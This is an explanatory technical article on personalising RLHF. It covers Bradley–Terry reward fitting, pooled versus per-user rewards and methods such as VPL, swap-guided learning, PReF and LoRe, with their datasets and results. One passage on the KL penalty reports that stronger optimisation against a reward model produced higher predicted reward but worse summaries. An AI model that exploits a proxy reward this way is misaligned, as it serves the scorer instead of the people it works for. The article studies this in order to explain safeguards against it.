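# Personalising language models: inferring a reward for each user before reinforcement learning, and the alternatives

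## How reward inference and reinforcement learning work, and what personalising them adds

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give the responses people prefer. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a scoring program called a reward model learns to predict their choices. The language model is then trained to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Developers apply RLHF after a model has learned to continue text and has been trained on example answers that people wrote. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

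Standard RLHF pools everyone's comparisons and learns one scoring function from them. Personalised RLHF learns a different function for each user, so the same model can serve both a reader who wants two sentences and one who wants two pages. This requires enough comparisons from each person, labelled with who made them. Researchers disagree on whether learning a separate reward for each user is the most efficient way to personalise a model.

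### From comparisons to a reward

A preference label is one person's choice between two responses to the same prompt. Reward inference means fitting a scoring function to such labels, and it nearly always rests on the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The model gives each response y to a prompt x a hidden score r(x, y), the reward. The probability that a person picks y₁ over y₂ depends only on the gap between the two rewards:

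P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If the gap is 0, the model predicts an even split. It predicts that the person will choose the better response 73% of the time if the gap is 1, and 88% of the time if the gap is 2. The model therefore allows for inconsistent choices, especially when two responses are close in quality.

To fit the reward, developers look for the function r that makes the observed choices most probable. With n labels, they minimise the loss

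L(r) = −(1/n) Σ log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

A pair adds 0.31 to the sum if the reward model scores the chosen response 1 point above the rejected one, and 1.31 if the chosen response scores 1 point below. Training widens the score gaps that match people's choices and shrinks or reverses those that don't. The reward model is usually a copy of a language model with the layer that outputs words replaced by one that outputs a single number.

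Labels of this kind give no information about the absolute level of the reward. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example that rewards of 100 and 50 for two responses fit the data exactly as well as rewards of 50 and 0.

### From a reward to a policy

In the second stage the language model, which in this role goes by the name of policy (π), trains against the fitted reward. It starts from a reference policy (π₀), usually the model as it stood before RLHF, and pays a penalty for moving away from it. The objective is to maximise

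E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first term is the average reward of the policy's responses. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference policy, and is zero when the two are identical. The number β sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence.

The penalty is there because the reward model is only an approximation. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts and varied how strongly they optimised the policy against an early version of their reward model. Human judges rated the summaries as better after light optimisation. With stronger optimisation, the judges' ratings diverged from the predicted ones, and eventually higher predicted reward went with worse summaries.

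The policy that maximises the objective gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). A smaller β makes this policy favour higher-reward responses more strongly. For example, if the reference policy produces two responses equally often and their rewards differ by 1, the trained policy picks the better one 73% of the time at β = 1, 88% at β = 0.5 and more than 99.99% at β = 0.1. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same formula to train the policy on the labels without a separate reward model.

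A real language model has too many possible responses to list, so the two-stage method approaches the solution by trial and error. The policy generates a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy towards responses that scored well, in steps small enough to keep training stable.

### What pooling does to disagreement

Suppose two users compare the same two responses, A and B. The reward gap between A and B is +2 for the first user, who picks A 88% of the time, and −2 for the second, who picks A 12% of the time. If their labels are pooled in equal numbers, A wins 50% of the comparisons and the fitted gap is 0. Reinforcement learning then leaves the relative odds of A and B as they were in the reference policy, for both users. With a separate reward for each user, β = 1 and a reference policy that produces A and B equally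 often, each user would get their preferred response 88% of the time.

Two indifferent users would have produced the same 50%. Pooled labels therefore cannot show whether users are indifferent or have strong but opposing preferences, and the Bradley–Terry model treats both cases as noise.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, prove a general version. If k of the n labels for a pair favour y₁, setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives σ(gap) = k/n, so the fitted probability is the vote share. They call this majority voting because the response with more votes gets the higher reward for everyone. They also prove that the pooled estimate lies further from the minority's preferences than from the majority's, and that the minority's distance grows with the size of the majority. If 70% of the labels in the example come from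 the first user, A wins 65% of them, which is 23 percentage points from the first user's preference and 53 points from the second's. The fitted gap is about 0.63, and a policy trained on it with β = 0.1 will produce A 99.8% of the time.

The proof assumes that the reward gap for each pair can vary independently, which holds when each response appears in only one pair. When people compare responses A, B and C in every combination, the gap between A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C, so the gaps cannot all match the votes. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that the pooled reward then ranks responses by Borda count, the average share of comparisons that a response wins against the others. This can overrule a majority. Suppose three people rank A above B above C, and two people rank B above C above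 A. A beats B by three votes to two, but A wins 60% of its comparisons on average and B wins 70%, so B gets the highest reward. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) reports a result from Xiao and colleagues that pairwise majorities do prevail if a single evaluator labels each comparison. "Majority voting" is therefore an accurate description for two responses and a loose one for more, though under either rule everybody gets the same ranking.

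DPO drops the reward model, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) observes that it replaces the explicit reward with an implicit one and still leaves open whose preferences count.

How much personalising adds depends on how much people's preferences differ. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had participants from many countries rate responses from 21 language models. In their sample of the United States population, the most popular model had a 45% chance of being a participant's first choice when it appeared beside three others. Participants still disagreed when they had asked essentially the same question.

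### What a personal reward requires

Personalising replaces r(x, y) with a reward that also depends on the user. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) defines person i's reward as φ(x, y) · θᵢ, where φ is a list of features of the response and θᵢ is that person's list of weights. Each person's preferences follow their own Bradley–Terry model. If φ is the same for everybody, a system can learn it from the whole population and then only has to estimate θᵢ for each new user, which may take just a few examples.

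Personalisation seems to require only a small change to the data. Poddar and colleagues write that their method needs only one addition to standard RLHF, which is several labelled pairs from the same person. The policy must also either take a description of the user as an extra input or exist in a separate version for each user.

The costs fall under three budgets:

- **Population labels** are the preference labels that many users give to train the shared parts of the system. The developer pays for them once.
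- **New-user labels** are the ones that a person unseen in training must give before the system adapts to them. Every new user pays this cost in time and patience.
- **Sampled responses** are the ones that the policy writes and the reward model scores during reinforcement learning. They cost computation and no human labels.

Stiennon and colleagues' main dataset held 64,832 human comparisons, which took thousands of hours of labelling. Reinforcement learning then used a million sampled summaries, about 15 for every label, and took roughly 320 GPU-days (days of work for one graphics processor) for the larger model. Each doubling of the population labels between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by only about 1.1 percentage points.

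The two-stage method does not necessarily need more human labels than a direct one. Reward inference and DPO can train on exactly the same labels, and the many trials in the reinforcement learning stage use computation rather than new labels. A fitted reward can also get more out of the labels, because it scores responses that no person has seen. However, these scores become less reliable as the policy moves away from the responses that people compared. The developer may then have to collect new labels on the policy's current output and refit the reward, as Stiennon and colleagues did several times. Whether the two-stage method needs more labels therefore depends on how well each method generalises from them and how often the reward needs refitting.

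### Measures and datasets

Studies of personalisation mostly report reward accuracy and win rate. Reward accuracy is the share of held-out pairs (pairs kept back from training) in which the reward model scores the user's chosen response higher. Guessing gives 50%, and accuracy usually can't reach 100% because people's choices are inconsistent. Stiennon and colleagues' labellers, for example, agreed with one another on 72% of pairs. Win rate is the share of comparisons in which a judge, human or model, prefers one system's response to another's.

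Reward accuracy and win rate are not interchangeable. In *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) found that methods 20 points apart in reward accuracy could produce text of almost the same quality. Win rates depend heavily on the judge. When Rezk and colleagues used one method's own reward model to judge its output, that output beat the unadapted model's close to 100% of the time, although it resembled the users' real writing slightly less.

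PRISM, from Kirk and colleagues, is one of three datasets that recur in this research. It records the preferences of 1,500 real people, born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with language models, many about values or controversial subjects. They rated 68,371 responses on a sliding scale, and researchers turn these ratings into pairwise comparisons.

TL;DR is the set of Reddit summaries from Stiennon and colleagues. Its labels come from hired workers whom the researchers had trained to apply a common standard, so they reflect little personal taste. Li and colleagues kept the ten most active workers and replaced their choices with simulated ones, so that seven always preferred the longer summary and three the shorter. A DPO model trained on the pooled choices had a reward accuracy of 75% for the majority and 25% for the minority.

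Poddar and colleagues built UltraFeedback-P from an existing set of responses with scores for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. All its users are simulated, and each always picks the response that scores higher on one quality. In the two-user version, they removed every pair on which the users agreed. A pooled reward model scored 49.8% on this version, as the example of opposite gaps predicts. The filtering makes the dataset a good test of whether a method can tell users apart, but a poor guide to how much personalisation would help in ordinary use, where people agree about many things.

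| Dataset and study | Preferences | Training users | Labels per training user | Labels per new user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, Rezk and colleagues | real | 1,232 | 22 on average | 14.5 on average (139 users) |
| TL;DR, Rezk and colleagues | one of two styles | 10 | 2,097 | 100 (31 users) |
| TL;DR, Li and colleagues | simulated, by length | 10 | about 2,330 on average | none |
| UltraFeedback-P, two users | simulated, by quality | 2 | about 4,000 | 8 |
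| UltraFeedback-P, four users | simulated, by quality | 4 | about 7,500 | 2 to 8 |

The new users in UltraFeedback-P have the same preferences as the simulated users in training, so the model only has to identify, from a few answers, which of two or four known types each user belongs to. PRISM is much harder, with over a thousand real people and about twenty labels from each.

### Three positions

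Supporters of reward inference, including Poddar and colleagues, want an explicit reward for each user. They obtain it by inferring a hidden variable from the user's labels or by mixing reward components that all users share. They expect population labels to supply most of the information, so that a new user has to give only a few. Li and colleagues train the policy directly on each user's preferences, together with a small learned representation of that user, so they don't need separate reward models. Rezk and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning for each user or group of users requires too much computation at scale, and that adaptation should happen at run time with the model's weights fixed. This can be done through in-context learning, which places examples from the user's history in the prompt, or through reward-guided decoding, in which a reward model helps choose the words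 as the fixed model writes. Reward-guided decoding overlaps with the first approach because it still needs an inferred reward and drops only the reinforcement learning. *T-POP* (2025), itself a run-time method, describes compact models of each user's reward as more data-efficient than building large datasets of diverse preferences.

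## Inferring a hidden variable for each user

PRISM has about twenty labels per person on average, far too few to train a reward model from scratch for each user. Variational preference learning (VPL), which Poddar and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains one reward model on everybody's labels and gives it an extra input z, a list of numbers that represents one user's tastes. Nobody observes z, so the system infers it from the user's choices.

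Inferring a hidden variable for each user is the most complete version of the two-stage method. The system first learns how tastes vary from many users' labels. It then uses a new user's labels only to infer where that person falls within the variation, without any retraining.

### From a few labels to a personal policy

A network called the encoder reads several labelled pairs from one user and outputs a probability distribution over z. The distribution is a Gaussian (a bell curve), whose mean is the best guess at the user's z and whose variance shows how uncertain that guess is. The reward model takes a value of z together with the prompt and the response, so the Bradley–Terry model becomes

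P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x, z) = σ(r(x, y₁, z) − r(x, y₂, z))

The encoder and the reward model train together. For each user, training maximises

E[log σ(r(x, chosen, z) − r(x, rejected, z))] − w · KL(q(z) ‖ p(z))

Here q(z) is the encoder's distribution for that user, and the average is over values of z drawn from it. The prior p(z) is a fixed or learned Gaussian that is the same for every user, and w is a weight.

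The first term is high when the reward model gives a high probability to the choices the user made. If two users disagree about the same pair, the model can predict both choices accurately only if their values of z differ, so this term trains the encoder to put information about the user into z.

The second term penalises the encoder when its output differs from the prior. If the prior has mean 0 and variance 1, each number in z with mean m and variance v adds ½(m² + v − 1 − ln v) to the divergence. This amount is zero if the encoder outputs the prior regardless of the user's choices, and 2.3 if it outputs a mean of 2 with a variance of 0.25. The penalty discourages the encoder from memorising each training user as an isolated point. It also keeps users' values of z within the range that the prior covers, which matters when the policy is trained.

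A few labels can be enough to infer a user's type. If two types of user always make opposite choices, and a system predicts each type's choices correctly 75% of the time, each label triples the odds in favour of one type over the other. If six of a new user's eight labels favour the right type and two favour the wrong one, the odds in favour of the right type are 3⁶ / 3², or 81 to 1. Telling many types apart can take more labels, since eight answers to a fixed set of questions can form only 256 different patterns.

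VPL also reuses its population labels to give the encoder more training examples without new labelling. On the larger language datasets, Poddar and colleagues presented each labelled pair four or eight times, each time giving the encoder a different selection of the same user's other labels.

The second stage trains a single policy for all users. The system repeatedly draws a value of z from the prior, gives it to the policy as an input, and scores the policy's behaviour with the reward for that z, rescaled so that rewards are comparable across users. The policy learns to behave differently for different values of z. A new user then labels a few pairs, which VPL can choose for how informative they are. The encoder infers z from these labelled pairs, and the policy runs with that value.

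### Robot-control tasks

Poddar and colleagues carried out both stages only in simulated robotics, with simulated users. In a maze task, each user wanted a moving point to reach a particular goal and preferred positions closer to it. In a manipulation task, a robot arm had to put a box in one of two places, depending on the user. The reward models trained on 5,000 sets of labels for the maze and 10,000 for the arm. The policies then learned from recordings of earlier movements, 4 million steps for the maze and 5,000 attempts for the arm. The reward model scored these recordings for sampled values of z.

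In the maze, the pooled reward failed every user because averaging their rewards sent the policy to a place nobody had chosen. With the arm, the pooled reward made the policy choose arbitrarily between the two places. VPL's policy reached the right goal in the maze about as often as a policy that knew each user's goal in advance, and it also beat the baselines in a version with ten goals.

Two other tasks used a simulated household robot. In one, users ranked five places where the robot could leave a bowl, and VPL still outperformed the baselines with 100 users, each with their own ranking. In the other, users sorted kitchen objects by material or by function. Accuracy rose with the number of labels, because users agreed about many of the objects and labels on those didn't help tell users apart. Neither task involved reinforcement learning, since the robot chose the option with the highest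 inferred reward. The evidence on trained policies therefore comes from the maze and arm tasks, which had at most ten goals.

### Language tasks

In their language experiments, Poddar and colleagues trained reward models and measured their accuracy, but did not train a policy. They used UltraFeedback-P and a simpler dataset called Pets, in which responses describe animals. The two types of user in Pets agree that birds are best and rabbits worst, but disagree about cats and dogs. The results below are for reward models built on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019.

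| Dataset | User types | Pooled reward accuracy | VPL reward accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, all pairs | 2 | 94.9% | 100% |
| Pets, cats against dogs only | 2 | 63.3% | 100% |
| UltraFeedback-P | 2 | 49.8% | 74.8% |
| UltraFeedback-P | 4 | 53.5% | 61.5% |

VPL did slightly better with a larger model, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, scoring 76.4% on the two-type version of UltraFeedback-P against 47.2% for the pooled reward in a single run. VPL also tolerated some careless answers, and stayed ahead of the pooled reward when a quarter of the new user's labels were reversed. It fell to the same level when half were reversed, since the labels then contain no information about the user.

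These results show that an encoder can use eight labels to tell two types of user apart, but they cover four types at most. VPL's lead over the pooled reward fell from 25 percentage points with two types to 8 with four. Hard-to-judge responses don't fully explain the drop, because a standard reward model scored 77.0% and VPL 77.2% when Poddar and colleagues used only the labels of the type that values honesty. Much of the shortfall with four types therefore probably comes from the difficulty of working out which type a user belongs to, although the other three types may also be harder to predict. Some of the labels the encoder reads in the four-type version can't separate particular types, because those types agree on them.

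The language experiments also leave open how to sample z when training a policy. On UltraFeedback-P, Poddar and colleagues set the weight w to zero, which removes the second term of the objective, the one that keeps users' values of z close to the prior. A policy trained on draws from the prior might therefore never be trained on the values that real users produce. A developer could instead draw from the encoder's outputs for training users, but the language experiments tested neither approach. Later comparisons often leave the question open too. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), for example, includes VPL's reward model but omits its policy stage.

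### Posterior collapse

The main criticism of VPL is that z can end up carrying no information about the user. This happens through posterior collapse, in which the posterior, the distribution over z that the encoder infers from a user's labels, comes out the same whatever the labels are. The reward model then scores responses the same way for every user, as a pooled model does. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found this in VPL and proposed two causes. First, sparse, noisy labels make it hard for the encoder to compress a user's tastes into z, so z is unreliable early in training and the reward model learns to ignore it. Second, a strong reward model can explain most choices from the prompt and responses alone, so using z improves its predictions very little.

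To detect collapse, they created an opposite for each user by swapping the chosen and rejected responses in every pair. A working encoder should give the user and the opposite clearly different values of z. On Pets, the encoder built on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model did this, giving the opposite user roughly the original mean with its sign reversed and the same variance. This makes sense, because the swap reverses the user's apparent taste but doesn't change how much information the labels contain. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the user and the opposite had the same mean and variance. VPL's accuracy on Pets was 99.7% with the smaller model and 75.3% with the larger one, which fits the idea that stronger reward models encourage collapse.

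Kim and Kim's reply to the problem, swap-guided preference learning, keeps VPL's overall design and makes three changes. One is an extra loss that trains the encoder to show the mirror pattern. With μ and ℓ for the mean and the logarithm of the variance, and μ′ and ℓ′ for those of the opposite user, the loss is

½(1 + cos(μ, μ′)) + 0.1 · ½(1 − cos(ℓ, ℓ′))

where cos measures whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction (1) or in opposite directions (−1). The loss is zero when the means are opposite and the log-variances point the same way.

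Another change replaces the single Gaussian with a more flexible distribution, which can have several peaks. The method draws z from the Gaussian and then shifts and stretches it in two steps. The encoder supplies extra information for these steps, c for the user and c′ for the opposite user. The shift depends on (c − c′)/2, which changes sign when the labels are swapped, and the stretch depends on (c + c′)/2, which stays the same. This separates the direction of a user's preferences from background information about the pairs.

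The remaining change is in how the reward model uses z. VPL appends z to the numerical representation of the response, whereas Kim and Kim use z to rescale and shift it, so that the clearer the signal about the user, the more it affects the reward.

| Dataset | Llama model | Pooled reward accuracy | VPL | Swap-guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 3B | 57.5% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Pets | 8B | 60.7% | 75.3% | 100% |
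| UltraFeedback-P, two types | 3B | 62.3% | 62.4% | 63.3% |
| UltraFeedback-P, two types | 8B | 62.6% | 62.7% | 63.7% |
| UltraFeedback-P, four types | 3B | 57.1% | 57.0% | 61.6% |
| UltraFeedback-P, four types | 8B | 57.4% | 57.1% | 62.2% |

These figures are not comparable with those of Poddar and colleagues. A pooled reward scores about 62% on Kim and Kim's two-type data but 50% on the original, which suggests that Kim and Kim's version contains many pairs on which the two types agree.

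With four types, VPL collapsed at every weight Kim and Kim tried, and none of the numbers in z varied noticeably between users. Under the swap-guided method, 82% to 96% of them did at the weight used for the table. That method raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points and training time by less than 2%. With two types, it raised accuracy by only about 1 point. VPL did not collapse in that case, since around 90% of the numbers in z varied, but it was no more accurate than the pooled reward. Preventing collapse is therefore not enough, because z can vary between users without helping to predict their choices.

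Kim and Kim also tested combinations of the changes, using the 8B model and four types. Without the flexible distribution, the other changes left accuracy at about 57%. The flexible distribution alone raised accuracy to 59.1%, and adding either the mirror loss or the new use of z raised it to about 62%. The new use of z helped most when labels were unreliable. When Kim and Kim reversed a quarter of the labels, the 3B model scored 61.4% with it and 58.1% without it.

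The method still depends on how many labels each user gives. With two to four labels instead of up to eight, the 3B model's lead over the pooled reward shrank from 4.5 points to 1.2. Kim and Kim measured only reward accuracy, so they don't show whether the better values of z produce better responses.

### Trained language policies and real users

Koo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences*, trained a language policy on inferred values of z, the hidden variable for each user. Their setting was federated, meaning that each user's labels stay on their device and a central server combines the model updates. Half the simulated users had labels about helpfulness and the other half about harmlessness. The policy wrote pairs of responses, the reward model chose between them for a given z, and DPO trained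 the policy on those choices. This stage used no human labels.

They also found collapse in VPL and attributed it to the second term of the objective. Raising the predicted probability of a choice from 50% to 75% adds only 0.41 to the first term. At full weight, it would therefore take about six such choices to offset a divergence of 2.3, and with fewer the encoder does better by outputting the prior. That can't be the whole explanation, because Kim and Kim used weights of 0.00003 or less on UltraFeedback-P, and with two types VPL collapsed at the smallest weight but not at one ten times larger.

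GPT-4o judged the policies' responses against those of an unadapted model. FedBiscuit, the pooled method in the table below, trains one shared reward model for all users.

| Method | Helpfulness win rate, training users | Helpfulness win rate, new users | Harmlessness win rate, training users | Harmlessness win rate, new users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward | 47.3% | 47.6% | 79.3% | 78.4% |
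| VPL | 56.2% | 49.3% | 83.8% | 75.2% |
| Koo and colleagues | 65.3% | 63.2% | 94.3% | 91.2% |

VPL helped the users it had trained on, but its advantage nearly disappeared for new users, for whom a shared encoder should be most useful. Koo and colleagues got better results by replacing the fixed prior with a mixture of the distributions inferred for other users and adding a loss that pulls users towards well-separated reference points in z. They used two reference points to match the two types of user in the data, information that wouldn't be available for a real population. The test covered only ten new users, and the encoder could read each one's whole local dataset. Their formula for the reward model is also puzzling because it uses z to adjust the scores of options A and B by amounts that don't depend on either option's content, so it is hard to see how z could favour helpful responses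 over harmless ones.

VPL has done worse than pooling on data from real users. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) tested it in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, using PRISM and Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous models. They kept only users with at least five labelled pairs, and only pairs on which automated judges disagreed. On Chatbot Arena, VPL's reward accuracy was 55–57%, compared with 68–69% for pooled reward models of the same sizes. On PRISM, it was 58%, compared with 62–64% for the pooled models.

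The comparison gives pooling an advantage, because the pooled models also trained on the labels that the filters removed. Part of this advantage comes from a real difference between the methods. A pooled reward can learn from somebody who labelled a single pair, whereas VPL needs several labels from the same person. On Chatbot Arena, only 131 of the 13,383 users passed the filters. VPL's hidden variable therefore has to improve predictions enough to make up for the labels VPL can't use.

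Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, also found that VPL did worse than a pooled reward on PRISM, TL;DR and a third dataset, PersonalLLM. For new users, VPL scored 1.4 points lower on PRISM, which is within the variation between runs, and 3.7 points lower on TL;DR with 150 labels per training user. Raising the number of labels per training user from 100 to 150 improved the pooled reward on TL;DR by 1.4 points but did not improve VPL. Like Kim and Kim, Koo and colleagues, and Ryan and colleagues, they were comparing VPL with their own method, so they had less reason to tune VPL well.

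Lee and colleagues' method keeps a variational encoder but builds each user's reward from a small set of components that all users share. Its accuracy for new users on PRISM was 61.6%, compared with 60.2% for the pooled reward and 58.8% for VPL. Much of the improvement came from the prior, as it did for Koo and colleagues. When Lee and colleagues used the standard Gaussian instead of a prior learned from the shared components, accuracy fell to 60.3%, almost the same as for the pooled reward.

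## Building each user's reward from shared components

Lee and colleagues' shared components come from a simpler approach, in which each component scores one aspect of a response, such as its length or formality. A user's reward is a weighted sum of these scores, with weights specific to that user. If a few shared aspects explain most differences in taste, a new user's labels only have to determine a handful of weights, so most of the data a personal reward would otherwise need is unnecessary.

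### The cost of separate reward models

An alternative to shared components is to train a separate reward model on each user's comparisons alone. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, found that such a model needed more than 500 comparisons from the user to perform at its best. With 5 to 40 comparisons it did poorly, even when they trained only its final layer to limit overfitting. At half a minute each, 500 comparisons would take a user more than four hours, and the average PRISM participant gave about 20.

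Separate models are wasteful because each one has to relearn what nearly everybody agrees on, such as that a relevant answer is better than an irrelevant one. Suppose a reward model has 500 adjustable weights and there are 1,000 users. Separate models would need 500,000 weights in total. Six shared components of 500 weights each would need 3,000, and six weights for each user would add 6,000, for a total of 9,000. Each additional user would then add six weights instead of 500.

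This calculation counts parameters and doesn't set a limit on the number of labels needed. A choice between two nearly identical responses reveals little about any weight, and people's choices are inconsistent, so estimating six weights can take many more than six labels. But penalising large weights can make it possible to fit a model with fewer labels than it has weights. The 3,000 shared numbers are useful only if the training users' tastes vary enough to reveal the components.

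### Learning components and weights together

Shenfeld and colleagues call their method PReF, for personalisation via reward factorisation. Person i's reward is again θᵢ · φ(x, y), where φ(x, y) contains the response's component scores and θᵢ contains the person's weights. Suppose the components measure length and formality, and response A scores 1 point higher than B on length and 2 points lower on formality. For a user with weights of 2 for length and 0 for formality, A's reward is 2 higher than B's, and the user picks A 88% of the time. For a user with weights of 0 and 1, A's reward is 2 lower, and the user picks A 12% of the time. A user with weights of 1 and 0.5 is indifferent because the two rewards are equal.

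If the components are known, finding a user's weights is ordinary logistic regression, and training can't get stuck in a poor solution. Learning the components and the weights at the same time is much harder, because the reward multiplies one unknown by the other. Many different solutions make identical predictions. For example, the predictions stay the same if every component is doubled and every weight halved, or if the signs of both are reversed. Shenfeld and colleagues found that the components or the weights often grew very large, which hurt performance. Training can also settle in many poor solutions, because an uninformative component provides no useful signal for fitting the users' weights on it, and uninformative weights provide little signal for improving the component. Models trained on the same data from different random starting points can therefore end up very different.

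PReF gets its starting components and weights from singular value decomposition, a standard technique for finding the main patterns in a table of numbers, instead of setting them randomly. Each row of the table is a user, each column is a pair of responses, and each entry records which response the user chose. For example, if there are four users and four pairs, two users might always choose the longer response and two the shorter. With choices written as +1 and −1, every row is then either the same pattern or its opposite. One component, with a weight of +1 for the first two users and −1 for the others, reproduces all 16 entries. Real tables are noisy and mostly empty, so the decomposition only approximates the components and weights.

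Shenfeld and colleagues next train a neural network to reproduce the component scores from the text of the prompt and responses, so that it can score responses outside the table. They then adjust the network and the users' weights together to make the observed choices as probable as possible, while penalising the squared size of the users' weights to stop the scale from drifting. When they trained ten models on the same data, leaving out either the decomposition or the penalty made the results vary more from model to model. Leaving out the decomposition had a large effect, particularly for new users.

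More components can describe users' tastes more finely, but they require estimating more weights for each new user. On a version of PRISM with simulated labels, 40 per new user, performance improved little beyond six components.

### What PReF saves, and a test with volunteers

Shenfeld and colleagues report that PReF needs roughly 20 labels from a new user to perform as well as a separate reward model trained on about 500. This saving doesn't count the population labels used to learn the shared components, which numbered about 110,000 for their version of PRISM. If 20 labels per new user are enough there too, PReF saves 480 labels per person and needs fewer labels in total once a service has more than about 230 users.

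PReF was also tested on 28 volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers in science and engineering at Harvard and MIT. The components came from simulated users, each with two preferences from a list of 14, such as concise or humorous responses. Each volunteer compared 30 pairs of responses. PReF selected the first 15 pairs to be informative and used the volunteer's choices to estimate their weights. In the other 15, one response was GPT-4o's default answer and the other was a personalised revision of it. The volunteers did not know that the two sets of pairs had different purposes.

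The volunteers preferred the personalised response 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57.4% to 76.6%. This is good evidence that components learned from simulated users can help real ones. The interval is about twice as wide as it would be for 420 independent comparisons, which fits how much the volunteers differed. Some preferred the personalised response almost every time, while others had almost no preference.

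However, the study doesn't isolate the effect of personalisation. GPT-4o wrote many revisions of each default answer in different styles, and PReF selected the one with the highest inferred reward for each volunteer. Selecting from the same revisions with a reward pooled across users might also have beaten the default answer, but Shenfeld and colleagues did not test this. The study also didn't use reinforcement learning.

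### Reward features and LoRe

Two other groups proposed nearly the same reward in 2025. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the final layer of a language model with several outputs, one per component. It trains the whole network along with the users' weights by standard gradient descent, with no decomposition beforehand. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) starts from an existing reward model and keeps it fixed. This model turns each response into a list of 4,096 numbers, and LoRe learns only how to combine them into components.

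LoRe is therefore very small, with about 31,000 parameters for six components and 1,000 training users, compared with about 2.4 million for the version of VPL that Bose and colleagues tested. LoRe also requires each user's weights to be non-negative and sum to one. This limits the scale of the weights, but it also prevents a user from having a negative weight on a component. LoRe therefore needs two components to represent both people who like long responses and people who dislike them, whereas PReF can use one component and give the two groups weights of opposite sign.

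Barreto and colleagues tested their method on simulated users who each liked or disliked 13 measurable properties of a response, such as its length or its share of adverbs. The method learned its components only from the users' choices. With ten labels from each new user, it predicted about 70% of their choices, and with 30 labels about 77%, compared with 63% for a pooled reward. On the four-type version of UltraFeedback-P, the method scored 61.6% and VPL scored 61.5%.

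They also fitted personal weights to the features inside the pooled reward model, which had been trained on the same choices without data on who made them. With ten labels, this was no better than pooling, which suggests that developers need to know who gave each population label to learn useful components. But the pooled model had 1,024 features and the personalised one only 32, so part of the difference may come from having too many weights to fit to ten labels.

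Bose and colleagues reported larger gains on real data. On PRISM, with fewer than four labels per person on average, LoRe's accuracy for new users was 71.0%, compared with 61.0% for a pooled reward. Lee and colleagues, however, found LoRe no better than pooling on PRISM. If the 10-point gain can be reproduced, personal rewards would need very few labels from each user.

LoRe also did well on PersonalLLM, where it scored 93.3% for new users with the most varied tastes, against 86.4% for the pooled reward. This dataset suits LoRe unusually well because each simulated user's preferences have exactly the form it assumes, a weighted average of the scores from ten existing reward models, with non-negative weights that sum to one. The simulated users in Barreto and colleagues' main experiments also have rewards that are weighted sums. Such tests can show whether a method recovers shared components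 that exist, but not whether real people's tastes have this structure.

Barreto and colleagues partly attempted a harder test by treating eight or ten existing reward models as the users. They trained on all but one and used 50 labels to adapt to the one left out. Their method matched or beat the pooled reward in most cases. But each reward model reflects the average opinion of many people, so the test probably includes less disagreement than one with individual users would.

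### More users or more labels from each

A developer with a fixed budget can collect many labels from a few people or a few labels from many. Barreto and colleagues analysed this choice by asking how far a model's average loss on the training data can be from its average loss in the whole population. Suppose m people, drawn at random, each give n labels, and the loss is scaled to lie between 0 and 1. For any given model, the difference is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no greater than

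(1 / 3m) · [g + √(g² + 18gm(W/n + B))], where g = ln(2/δ)

W measures how much the loss varies across one person's labels, averaged over people. B measures how much the average loss varies from one person to another. Collecting more labels from the same people reduces W/n but leaves B unchanged, because it doesn't make those people any more representative. Adding people reduces the effect of both.

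The table shows the bound for illustrative values of W = 0.04, B = 0.01 and δ = 0.05.

| People | Labels per person | Total labels | Bound on the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 0.043 |
| 100 | unlimited | unlimited | 0.042 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 0.011 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.006 |

With 100 people, collecting unlimited labels from each person instead of 100 barely improves the bound. For a fixed total number of labels, the bound is lowest when every label comes from a different person.

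However, one label per person would not be enough to learn personal rewards. If every training user has their own weights and gives only one label, some set of weights can explain that label whatever the components are, so the labels provide almost no information about the components. The bound describes how well the training data represent the population and does not count the labels needed to estimate each person's weights. To apply it to their own method, Barreto and colleagues assume that each person supplies a further set of labels for estimating those weights. In practice, once each person has given enough labels to estimate their weights, it is better to recruit more people than to collect hundreds of labels from each.

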